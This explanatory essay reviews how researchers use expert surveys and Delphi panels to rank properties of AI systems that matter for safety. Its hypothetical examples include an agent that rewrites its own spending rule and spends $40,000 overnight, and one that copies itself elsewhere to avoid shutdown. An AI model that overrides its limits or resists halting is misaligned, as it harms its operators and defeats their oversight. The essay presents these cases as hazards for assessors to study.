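# Asking experts which properties of AI systems matter for safety

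## What is asked of experts, and why

Assessing the safety of an AI system means examining its properties, such as whether its operator can interrupt it or how long it runs without a reset. A system has far more properties than anyone has time to examine, and neither accident records nor theory settles which matter most. Researchers have therefore asked experts, either in a single survey or through the Delphi method, in which the same anonymous group answers questions in repeated rounds.

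Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own. This one writes software, buys computing time and works overnight unsupervised. An assessor has two weeks to judge whether the company can safely release it. The assessor could check whether an operator can halt the agent mid-task, whether it keeps memories between jobs, whether it can modify its own code, and dozens of other things. If each check takes two or three days, there is time for only about five. A list that experts had already ranked by importance would help the assessor choose them.

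### Properties, hazards and risks

A safety-relevant property, which some writers call a "characteristic" or "trait", is a feature of an AI system, or of its setting, that causally affects how likely or how severe harm is. The causal condition limits which features count. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) leaves out features that only correlate with safety, such as a system's price. The definition includes the setting because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, the European Commission asks developers of the most advanced models to consider the surrounding system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available when it runs.

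Suppose an AI agent has the property "can modify its own code", and its program contains a rule that it must ask a person before spending more than $100. One night the rule blocks a task, so the agent rewrites the file that holds the rule, and by morning it has spent $40,000. The lost money is the harm. The risk is the possibility of that harm, and the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, in this case the agent working without its spending rule. If nothing it buys that night costs much, no harm follows. An assessor can look for the property in advance because the agent has had it since installation.

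Writers on AI do not always distinguish properties from risks. The term "risk source" is close in meaning to "property", and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) mentions definitions on which a risk is a possible unwanted event and a risk source is its underlying cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts rated 24 "risks", one of which, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is a property by the definition above. The difference matters to the assessor because an expert who rates loss of control as a grave risk has given an opinion on how bad it would be, but has not said whether to look at self-modification or at something else.

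### Capability, propensity, affordance

"Can modify its own code" covers several properties that an assessor would test in different ways. A capability is what a system can do when it tries or when someone makes it try, such as writing a working change to its own program. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as making those changes when a rule gets in its way instead of stopping to ask. An affordance is what the setting lets it do, such as write to the files it runs from.

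The assessor may only need to read the permission settings to check the affordance. Checking the capability requires a test, and checking the propensity requires many runs in situations where changing the code would be convenient. The remedies also differ. Making the files read-only blocks the change however skilled or inclined the agent is, unless it finds another way to access them. Training the agent to leave its code alone addresses the propensity but doesn't change the agent's skill or permissions.

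The European code calls for developers to consider all three. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) as an example of a propensity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example of an affordance. Some properties fit none of the three terms. One is whether people can interpret a system's internal states, which still affects how soon an operator would notice a problem.

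### Two meanings of elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining the judgements of knowledgeable people. Capability elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model good tools, presents the task in several ways, allows many attempts and records the best result, since one failure may show only that the instructions were poor. Both methods could be used to study the same property, such as a model's ability to alter itself. An evaluator would have the model try to alter a copy of itself inside a sealed test environment, and thirty researchers would judge how much it would matter if the model succeeded.

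### Why ask people at all

AI assessors usually have no base rate, meaning the frequency of an event in a known population. By contrast, a motor insurer with enough claims on file can work out how often cars with a given kind of brake collide, without asking for anyone's opinion. Some of the AI harms that worry researchers most have never happened. Others have happened a few times, but with systems unlike the one being assessed, and a record of chatbots that could not edit files is a poor guide to an agent that can. Saeri and colleagues give limited data and rapid change as their reasons for using Delphi.

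Other fields face the same difficulty. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, says there is typically little data on either the likelihood or the magnitude of emerging risks. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, argue that formal elicitation is one of very few options when policy has to be made before the evidence is conclusive. Someone who has to assess an AI system by its release date is also deciding before the evidence is conclusive.

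Experts' answers are evidence of informed belief. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines structured elicitation as a quantitative process for capturing what experts believe. If a panel puts the chance of some harm at 10%, that number is the panel's judgment, not a rate observed in actual cases. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

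Belief of this kind still has some value. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) sorts the material that decision-makers use by how much evidence supports it. Knowledge is highly confirmed, and speculation has little or no support. Between them is a broad category that Dalkey called opinion, which has some basis but also a reasonable chance of being false. Most expert views on which properties of AI systems matter are probably opinion in this sense, though some are closer to speculation.

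Pooling opinions helps, within limits. When respondents estimate a number, the median answer is always at least as close to the true value as half the individual answers are. If the true value lies below the median, everyone who answered at or above the median is at least as far off as the median is, and the same holds in reverse. This guarantee is weak, and it doesn't protect against an error that the whole group shares. As Dalkey observed, a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. The guarantee also applies only if there is a true value. The number of bugs in a program has one, but a score of 4 out of 5 for the "importance" of self-modification has none that anyone could later look up, unless the question ties the scale to something observable.

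### Three ways to get a list

Listing the properties that matter for safety takes the least work when a few authors read the literature and write the list themselves, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did. Such a list shows that there is an argument for each property, and usually what the argument is, but not how many other researchers accept it or whether they would rank one property above another. It will probably miss any danger that nobody has written about, unless the authors think of it themselves.

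A one-off survey questions a larger group and shows how opinion is spread at one date, usually as a set of percentages. For example, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about safeguards rather than properties. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the area of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce systemic risk. Percentages alone don't show why people differ. If half the respondents score "can modify its own code" at 5 and the other half at 2, the first half may have in mind an agent with full write access, and the second an agent that can only propose edits to a human reviewer.

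In a Delphi study, respondents answer a first round of questions, are shown the group's answers and reasons without names, and may then revise their own answers. In the self-modification case, the written reasons would reveal the two readings, and the organisers could split the item in two. Any remaining disagreement would more likely be about AI than about the wording. Delphi requires more work from respondents and often relies on a small panel that the organisers have picked by hand. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, recommend it for forward-looking questions on which expert opinion is the only evidence, and advise against it where the evidence is already strong or the study needs a large representative sample. They also report the criticism that its results replicate poorly and depend on who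 sits on the panel.

Few surveys or Delphi studies have asked experts directly about the properties of AI systems. Most have asked about risks, safeguards, research areas or thresholds, so readers need to check what the respondents rated before applying a result to properties.

### How Delphi began

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, developed the Delphi method in its work for the US Air Force. Khodyakov and colleagues date its creation to the late 1940s and early 1950s. By 1949, the RAND researcher Olaf Helmer was sending questions by teletype to respondents in Washington. According to Dalkey, he and Helmer added the step that distinguishes Delphi from a survey in 1953, when they began repeating the questions with controlled feedback between rounds.

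An early subject was nuclear war. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The work was secret for years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first journal account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

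Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explained the design as a remedy for the faults of committees. In a meeting, the person who talks most tends to sway the group, even though how much people talk is not a guide to how much they know. Anonymous questionnaires weaken that influence, and controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the exercise can end without anyone giving way. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ in the last round, but many later users have treated agreement as the goal. Dalkey warned that agreement does not guarantee sound answers, and nobody could check the figure of 167 to 360 bombs.

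In 1968, RAND tested the method in ten experiments in which students answered some 350 questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. In an earlier experiment, two groups answered twenty such questions twice. One group saw the first-round results before answering again, and the other was only asked to think again. The second group's answers were as accurate as the first's, and on all but two questions they converged about as much. Some of the benefit of a second round may therefore come from reconsidering, which a survey could also ask respondents to do.

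### Where the list fits in risk assessment

Risk managers commonly divide their work into four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate whether they are acceptable, and treat those that are not. The European Commission's chapter uses the same sequence under slightly different names, and sends the developer back to the first step after every treatment. For the agent, identification means noticing that it can modify its own code and might delete the spending rule. Analysis means estimating how often it would do so and how much money it could lose. Evaluation means comparing that estimate with the loss the company is prepared to accept. Treatment might mean making the files read-only, after which the assessor looks for risks again.

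A list of properties from experts is most useful in the first step, when the assessor is deciding where to look. It can also inform the analysis if the experts have judged how strongly each property affects probability or severity. It cannot settle the evaluation, because how much risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and what they would get in return, and AI experts have no special authority on that question.

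Getting from a blank page to a list that an assessor can use takes six pieces of work, in this order:

1. Draw up the candidate list, meaning the properties that the experts will rate. "Can modify its own code" may go in as one entry or as separate entries for skill, inclination and access.
2. Choose the panel, the people who will answer.
3. Word the questions and choose the scale. "How important is this property?" and "How much does it raise the chance of serious harm?" can produce different rankings.
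4. Run the rounds and apply a consensus rule, a numerical test, fixed in advance, of whether the panel counts as agreeing on an item. An example from Khodyakov and colleagues is that 75% of the answers lie above 7 on a scale from 1 to 9.
5. Sort the properties into a taxonomy, a set of categories with a stated rule for what goes in each.
6. Put the list to use. For each property the assessor needs an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as the share of test runs in which the agent edits its own files. The assessor also needs a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the developer must carry out a further assessment or add a safeguard.

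## Drawing up the list of candidate properties

Respondents can rate only the properties on the candidate list. If the list omits "keeps memories between jobs", the study produces no score for memory, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the experts thought memory unimportant. An item that is too broad also loses information. The panel of Saeri and colleagues rated "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" as one item, defined to cover eight capabilities, including deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. An assessor with time to test for only two of the eight can't tell from the score which two to choose.

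Duplicates can also distort the results by splitting votes. Suppose 30 experts each name the one property they would check first, and 16 of them favour the operator's ability to stop the agent. If the list contains both "has an off switch" and "operator can halt it mid-task", those 16 votes may split eight and eight, and another property with ten votes would then come first.

### The 2019 survey of characteristics

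When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published their survey in January 2019, researchers usually studied a safety problem in one particular kind of system. For example, they asked how to interrupt a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues doubted that such problems take the same form in every kind of system, so they listed properties of systems instead of risks, partly to show developers which design choices might avoid a problem.

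"Survey" here means a review of the literature in AI safety, cybernetics, machine learning and safety engineering. The review did not involve polling a panel or ranking the entries.

They drew up two lists. One contains ten characteristics that they considered known, or strongly suspected, to affect safety:

| Group | Characteristic | Question about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Scrutability and interpretability | Can people identify its goals, predict its behaviour and interpret its internal states? |
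| Internal | Persistence | Does it run for long periods without a reset? |
| Internal | Self-model | Does it have a model of itself that lets it predict the effects of changing its own goals, body or behaviour? |
| Internal | Disposition to self-modify | Does its design let it change its own sub-goals, behaviour or capabilities to serve an overall goal? |
| Effect of the environment on the system | Adaptation through feedback | Does it change its behaviour in response to the results of its actions? |
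| Effect of the environment on the system | Access to itself or its reward system | Can it alter its own code, or the mechanism that generates its reward? |
| Effect of the environment on the system | Access to input and output channels | Can it change the number, performance or nature of its channels and actuators? |
| Effect of the environment on the system | Operator's ability to intervene | Can an operator halt it, modify it or update its goals while it is in use? |
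| Effect of the system on the environment | Embodiment | Can it act physically, for example through a robotic hand or a car's steering? |
| Effect of the system on the environment | Required for preventing harm | Do people rely on it to prevent harm, for example in an energy grid? |

Persistence lets a system detect slow patterns over months of running. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a persistent system also has more time to drift from its specification, meet conditions unlike those it was built for, suffer component failures, and carry out long-term strategies that its operator overlooks. For example, an agent that has been running since March may still be acting on an instruction it misread in April, a mistake that a daily restart would have cleared.

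A self-model allows a system to plan changes to itself. The agent with the $100 spending rule could work out in advance that deleting the rule would let it finish the task. Without a self-model, it might still delete the rule, but only by accident or trial and error. The self-model may also be wrong, for example if the agent expects to be able to undo a purchase when it can't. However, the paper notes that an advanced system may be safer if it knows its own limits. Two experts could therefore give "self-model" the same high score for opposite reasons.

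The item on the operator's ability to intervene combines several properties. Interruptibility means that an operator can halt the system. Corrigibility means that the operator can correct it, and the item also covers whether the system cooperates when the correction conflicts with its goals. The item also includes fail-safe behaviour in an emergency stop. For example, if someone halts an agent halfway through paying forty invoices, it should not pay the first twenty again when it restarts. An agent could do well on one of these properties and badly on another, so a single score for the whole item would be hard to interpret.

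The other list is exploratory. It covers characteristics that could prove relevant, in eight groups:

- **Interaction:** whether the system has inputs, outputs or both, and how they are timed. Even a system with no inputs can do damage if its output is wrong.
- **Computation:** whether the system can in principle compute anything that a general-purpose computer can. A planner with that power could enter an endless loop and demand more and more resources.
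- **Integration:** what the system depends on, such as energy, data, networks and people. One that needs a GPS signal may fail when the signal does.
- **Anticipation:** whether the system can model the world, its own body, other agents or its own mind. A game-playing program with no model can't foresee that a move will kill its character.
- **Supervision:** how complete, frequent and prompt the feedback is that people give the system.
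- **Modification:** who or what can change the system, and how deeply. A late change just before deployment can make earlier testing worthless.
- **Motivation:** where the system's goals come from, whether they change, and how it weighs the present against the future or itself against others.
- **Achievement:** how precisely people can define success, and whether the system does one task once or many tasks with no fixed repertoire.

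The two lists overlap. Interruptibility, for instance, appears again under modification. They are separate because the shorter one is meant to guide design and evaluation, and the exploratory one to prompt research. An organiser who combined them without removing duplicates would ask the panel about some properties twice.

### What qualifies as a candidate

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues excluded price because they required every characteristic to be an intrinsic cause of safety. Without this rule, they say, every property would belong on the list. An organiser can apply the rule by imagining that one property changes while everything else stays fixed. Raising the agent's price from $20 to $200 a month doesn't change how likely it is to delete its spending rule, but making the program files read-only makes deletion less likely.

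It is not always clear which properties qualify. A lower price, for example, could lead to more harm by attracting many more customers, some of them careless. The word "intrinsic" presumably excludes properties that affect harm only in this way. It can't mean "internal to the system", because the list includes the operator's ability to intervene. A workable reading is that a property qualifies if it helps explain how the system comes to cause harm, not just how many people use it.

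The authors also limited the shorter list to failures of design, specification or behaviour, leaving out malicious or careless use of a system that works as intended. The list therefore omits knowledge of how to build a weapon, although many assessors would now test for it early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the reason for including such abilities: a system with little autonomy could still help a harmful user.

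The authors say they did not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality. These properties have since become central to how researchers describe AI agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose components include autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Of these five, only persistence has its own entry in the 2019 list of ten, though some of the ten concern kinds of access. Like the 2019 list, these newer lists are their authors' own selections.

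### Reading the list for language-model agents

Some of the 2019 entries, most clearly persistence, need rewording before a panel could rate them for today's agents. A language model usually begins each conversation with the same fixed weights, the numbers set during training, so in one sense it resets all the time. But the agent built around it may save notes and read them the next day. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a personal assistant that keeps context across conversations and remembers preferences while it arranges travel. Restarting such an assistant wouldn't clear what it had stored, so asking what carries over from one job to the next would be more useful than asking how long the program has been running.

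In 2019, "persistence" referred to how long a system runs. Writers use several names for this property. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which drew attributes of agents from 21 works, traces the term "temporal coherence" to one author, while others wrote about long-term memory or learning from past interactions. "Persistence" has also acquired a second meaning. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) describes tests of whether models can replicate, persist and spread in controlled environments, and there persistence is the ability to stay in operation. The two meanings call for different checks and should be separate items.

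Embodiment also covers fewer of the ways a system can affect the world than it seems to. The agent that spent $40,000 overnight had no body and acted through accounts and purchasing systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, has an entry for this called "system reach", which ranges from a single internal system, through several internal systems, to third-party systems.

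No survey or Delphi study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts to rate such properties directly. The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest, but nearly all its items are risks. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews in which developers of AI agents ranked the risks relevant to their own product. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi process to estimate the parameters of risk models, such as probabilities. An earlier survey asked AI researchers how likely future systems were to have certain traits, but not how much those traits would matter for safety. Evidence on how to draw up a list therefore has to come from studies of related subjects.

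### Open and fixed first rounds

Organisers can start with an open round, in which respondents suggest properties and the organisers turn the answers into a list, or they can fix the list before anyone answers.

From late 2019 to October 2020, SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, ran a Delphi study that began with an open round. The study covered ethical and human rights issues and ways to address them. A few of the issues, such as lack of transparency, are close to being system properties. The main accounts are *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023).

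The first round had five open questions. Respondents listed the three most important issues, the current approaches they knew of, the pros and cons of those approaches, their own proposals, and the criteria society should use to choose among measures. The team read the 41 usable responses and tagged their themes, which produced 20 issues. Lack of transparency came up 19 times, and bias and lack of privacy came up 17 times each.

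The list in the second round was much longer, with 39 issues and 52 measures. The team had added entries from its own case studies, interviews and online survey, paying particular attention to what respondents had left out. Nobody in the first round had named the environment as an issue, although it came up twice as a criterion for choosing measures. Once "impact on environment" was listed as an issue, it scored in the upper 18 of the 39. Santiago and colleagues call it a key concern in their summary, but their conclusion includes it among the issues that respondents did not prioritise. Its place in the upper half is weak evidence of importance, because the overall scores ran only from 2.81 to 4.05 on a five-point scale, and people may give a middling score to almost any serious-sounding item. Still, the result shows that experts who name three issues each from memory can leave out something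 they would not dismiss if they saw it on a list.

How often experts mentioned something was also a poor guide to how it was later rated. Twelve first-round answers mentioned loss of human decision-making, yet it scored in the lower ranges in the second round. Regulation was the most common answer to the questions about current and proposed measures. The team then offered 18 specific regulatory measures, such as an EU registration system for advanced robots, but none reached the top 15 of the 52. Only those 15 went forward, so nobody could choose regulation in the final round.

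Respondents may have liked regulation in general but disliked the specific versions they were asked about. They also thought those versions unlikely to happen, which lowered the scores because each score was an average of desirability, feasibility and probability. The level of detail probably mattered too, since several of the top-scoring measures were as broad as "education campaigns", and broad measures are easier to approve of. A list of properties could have the same fault if it mixed broad items such as "can modify itself" with specific ones such as "can write to its configuration file while running".

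Stahl and colleagues had hoped for agreement but report that clear priorities were hard to define. In the last round, 43 respondents could each choose three measures for immediate action. Methods for testing AI systems came first, with 16 respondents choosing them. Investigative journalism had scored highest in the second round, but only five respondents chose it this time. The researchers attribute the lack of clear priorities to "AI" being too broad a subject and to the issues depending on one another.

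The length and wording of the list may have contributed. Respondents had to rate 91 items on three criteria, or 273 ratings per person. Usable responses fell to 26 in that round, which also coincided with the start of the pandemic. Many items differed by less than 0.15 points, too little to support an exact ranking. Santiago and colleagues also say they could not be sure what respondents understood by phrases such as "stakeholder dialogue and scrutiny". They had no practical way to ask, because the answers were anonymous and given online.

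A fixed list avoids some of this. Saeri and colleagues took theirs from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 categories, and showed respondents a standard definition of each before they rated it. The drawback is that respondents have to use the organisers' categories, some of which are broad. The researchers acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks" combines national weapons programmes with individuals misusing ordinary tools. They accepted this because rating finer categories over three rounds would have been too much work for respondents.

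For *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, the researcher drafted the items and asked the panel to refine them, to save time and keep the items grounded in the literature. The same approach suits system properties, since published lists already exist. But a panel shown only the ten entries from 2019 could not have rated autonomy, so the organisers should add an open question to the first round.

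### From raw suggestions to finished items

However the organisers begin, they have to turn many suggestions into a list that people can rate, which takes five steps.

1. **Collect.** Gather suggestions from published lists, incident reports and respondents, and record where each came from. Language models can help with the sorting. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, a tutorial on medical guidelines, uses them to extract and classify content, and documents the models, the prompts and the human oversight.
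2. **Merge duplicates.** Combine two suggestions if the same check would settle both. Keep them apart if a system could have one without the other and the difference would matter to an assessor.
3. **Define.** Write one sentence for each item that says what an assessor would observe.
4. **Pilot.** Have a few people outside the team explain each item in their own words.
5. **Leave room for additions.** Let respondents propose new items in the first round, and decide in advance how to handle them.

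Merging properties because they seem similar can combine ones that should stay separate. In *Never trust, always verify*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected the properties of "trustworthy AI" from 100 documents and reduced them to 12. They treated beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (not doing harm) as parts of well-being, but a medical chatbot could help most of its users and injure a few. The 12 also include "safety", which works as a heading in a set of principles but not as a candidate property, because it is the outcome that the properties are supposed to explain. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists continuous operation under "autonomy to operate", although a system can run continuously while a person approves every action it takes.

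Definitions need as much care. SHERPA's second round listed "loss of freedom and individual autonomy" and "loss of human decision-making" as separate issues, but their definitions were almost the same. Both referred to how AI affects the way people analyse the world, make decisions, interact and see themselves. Respondents nevertheless put loss of freedom among the higher-scoring issues and loss of human decision-making among the lower ones. They may have been reacting to the labels. The team had piloted the first round with its own members and 38 outside advisers, but it piloted the second only with project members, who were perhaps too familiar with the material to notice the overlap.

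In *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics*, a Delphi study on how to define AI, 81% of the second-round participants wanted a more concise definition, and about half wanted to remove human-sounding terms such as "perceiving" and "deciding". The same advice applies to the wording of candidate properties. For example, "blocks shutdown commands" is better than "wants to stay on", because an assessor can observe whether an agent blocks a command, while experts could argue about whether software wants anything.

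Suppose the first round of a study on agents brings in six suggestions about stopping and memory. They reduce to three items:

| Raw suggestions | Item | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| "It has an off switch"; "an operator can stop it mid-task" | Operator can halt it | An authorised person can stop the system partway through a task. |
| "It doesn't resist shutdown" | Obstructs halting | The system tends to act in ways that prevent or delay attempts to stop it. |
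| "Nobody resets it between jobs"; "it keeps notes on earlier jobs"; "old instructions still affect it weeks later" | Carry-over between jobs | Information from earlier jobs stays available to the system and can change what it does in later ones. |

The off switch and resistance to shutdown are separate properties, because an agent can have a problem with either one alone. It might copy itself to another machine before anyone presses a working switch, or it might comply fully but run on a server that nobody on the night shift can reach. The assessor would check the switch by using it, whereas resistance is a propensity, so testing for it takes many runs.

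The three suggestions about memory describe different ways for information to carry over. For example, if the company resets the agent every evening but lets it read its notes every morning, information still carries over. The definition therefore refers to information carrying over, however it happens, and the organisers don't need a separate item for each way.

In the pilot, a reader might ask whether stopping the agent also stops any copies it has started. The organisers would then change the definition to "stop the system, and any copies it has started, partway through a task". Respondents can keep improving the items once the study begins. Under the protocol in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, panellists rate each item for clarity as well as importance, and can suggest rewording, merging or removing it.

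Someone in the first round might also write in "runs for days with nobody watching". None of the three items covers that, because an agent can work unattended for a week and carry nothing over to the next job. The organisers would add it as a fourth item in the second round. Experts would then rate it in one round fewer than the others, so the organisers should either run an extra round for it or report the difference beside its score.

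## Choosing the respondents

Different respondents can rate the same candidate list differently. Avery, Chalmers and colleagues (2015), in *The importance of stakeholder selection in core outcome set development*, asked patients, nurses and doctors to rate the same 68 outcomes that medical trials might measure. Patients rated 53 of them essential, nurses 47 and doctors 26. Patients thought trials should record every harmful side effect on the list, while doctors thought they should record only 58% of them.

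### Who counts as an expert

Some studies define experts by what they know and others by their stake in the result, as *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* notes. Definitions based on knowledge vary in scope. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning the harms of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, accepted anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. Someone whose only paper was about compressing images could answer Field's survey but would not have qualified for Saeri and colleagues' panel.

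Publications are easy to check, but a rule requiring them lets in anyone who has written about machine learning, however far from safety, and keeps out engineers whose employers don't let them publish. It also excludes people early in their careers, which is why *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) required a recent paper from faculty members but not from students or postdoctoral researchers. There is a little evidence for the criterion. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 participants in natural resource management, those with at least one publication or technical report were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

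Selecting respondents by **years in a role** includes practitioners who have never published, such as the person who restarts a company's agents when they fail. It also excludes newcomers, which is a drawback when the technology is new. Someone with fifteen years in AI may have spent twelve of them on systems that could not edit a file, so much of that experience may not apply to current agents.

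**Nomination by peers** finds people who are known for good judgement but have no papers or senior title. It misses people whom the nominators have never met, and perhaps those they disagree with. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' reputation among their colleagues predicts their accuracy. In six workshops on health, biosecurity and ecology, 123 experts predicted how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their field, and then answered the questions. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, but the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any workshop. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

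**Self-rated knowledge** is easy to collect, and organisers can ask for it item by item, but it favours confident people over modest ones. In the same workshops, self-ratings matched colleagues' ratings closely (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably predicted accuracy no better. Narrow questions may work better. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. Their education, publications and experience showed no relationship with accuracy, but their self-rated expertise in statistics showed a moderate one. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their field. These exploratory results suggest asking "How well do you know how agents store information between jobs?" instead of "Are you an expert in AI safety?", and letting people skip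 an item.

Each criterion excludes some useful people, so organisers can accept anyone who meets at least one of several. In *What is an expert?*, Caley, O'Leary and colleagues (2013) go further and model expertise as a set of interacting factors, using biologists who classify species as their example. Such a model needs evidence on how much each factor counts, which nobody seems to have for AI safety.

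### Recruitment routes

How organisers find respondents determines whether they can compute a response rate, the share of invited people who answer. A low rate increases the risk that the people who answered differ from those who didn't, but it doesn't prove that the results are biased.

| Route | Can organisers compute a response rate? | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication-based frame: inviting authors from chosen conferences or journals | Yes | Many academics and few practitioners; those interested in the subject reply more often |
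| Curated database: inviting people the organisers have picked | Yes | The panel reflects the organisers' contacts and their view of whose work matters |
| Snowball nomination: asking respondents to suggest others | Only if the organisers send and count every invitation | Colleagues with similar views |
| Open self-nomination: publishing a form or link | No | People with strong views or time to spare |
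| Quotas by field or region: filling a set number of places for each group | Depends on how they fill the places | Balanced group sizes, but possibly unusual people within each group |

Sampling from lists of published authors can reach thousands of people, but few reply. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) emailed 3,445 authors from AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, and received 98 completed surveys (2.8%). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had a response rate of 6.2% among authors from leading machine learning conferences. Its invitations said only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. A survey on system properties could use equally neutral wording.

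Spreading invitations evenly doesn't guarantee balanced replies. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) reports inviting 66,000 researchers from a sampling frame divided by region and discipline, of whom only 376 completed the survey. A quota instead applies to the people who answer. The childhood asthma study protocol in *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials* sets a target of about 30 people from each World Health Organization region, half of them clinicians and half parents.

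When researchers distribute a survey through an open link, they can't tell how many people saw it or how many chose not to answer. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) circulated its link through newsletters, online groups and a list of 18,851 university addresses, and recipients could pass it on.

### Three panels compared

A single panel of experts helped develop two guidelines on what researchers should report about clinical trials of AI systems: SPIRIT-AI (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) and CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). The panel rated reporting items, not system properties. A steering group of 15 experts identified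 people to invite, who could suggest others in a single round of snowballing. People who responded to a public announcement could also join. The team invited 169 experts, of whom 103 answered the first survey round and 91 the second.

The panel included computer scientists, statisticians, regulators, journal editors, company representatives and patients. They proposed 12 items that were missing from the original list of 29, which is a good reason to recruit widely. However, much of the panel came from the contacts of 15 people. The apparent response rate of 61% is also hard to interpret, because the two papers do not separate the people the steering group chose from those who joined in other ways.

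For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the organisers invited 303 people across five specialities: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They found candidates through influential papers, recommendations and their own networks. Seventy-six people (25%) replied. The organisers published the make-up of both the invited group and the respondents, so readers can see which groups were less likely to reply. Industry staff were 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of respondents. About 6 of the 52 people invited from industry replied, compared with about 30 of the 103 from non-profits.

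The organisers suggest that academics and non-profit staff may worry more about AI risks than practitioners do. All 76 respondents rated safeguards in every risk area, so recruiting by speciality affected the results less than it might seem. The 14 or so specialists in discrimination, for example, also rated safeguards against biological weapons. In each area, most ratings came from people who specialised in something else.

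Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard the name. Safety researchers knew the safety ideas better than the other groups, but knew some standard machine learning concepts less well.

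Respondents more familiar with AI safety tended to disagree more with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Someone who agrees has little reason to score a property such as "obstructs halting" highly, so the proportion of safety researchers on a panel could determine whether that property makes the final list.

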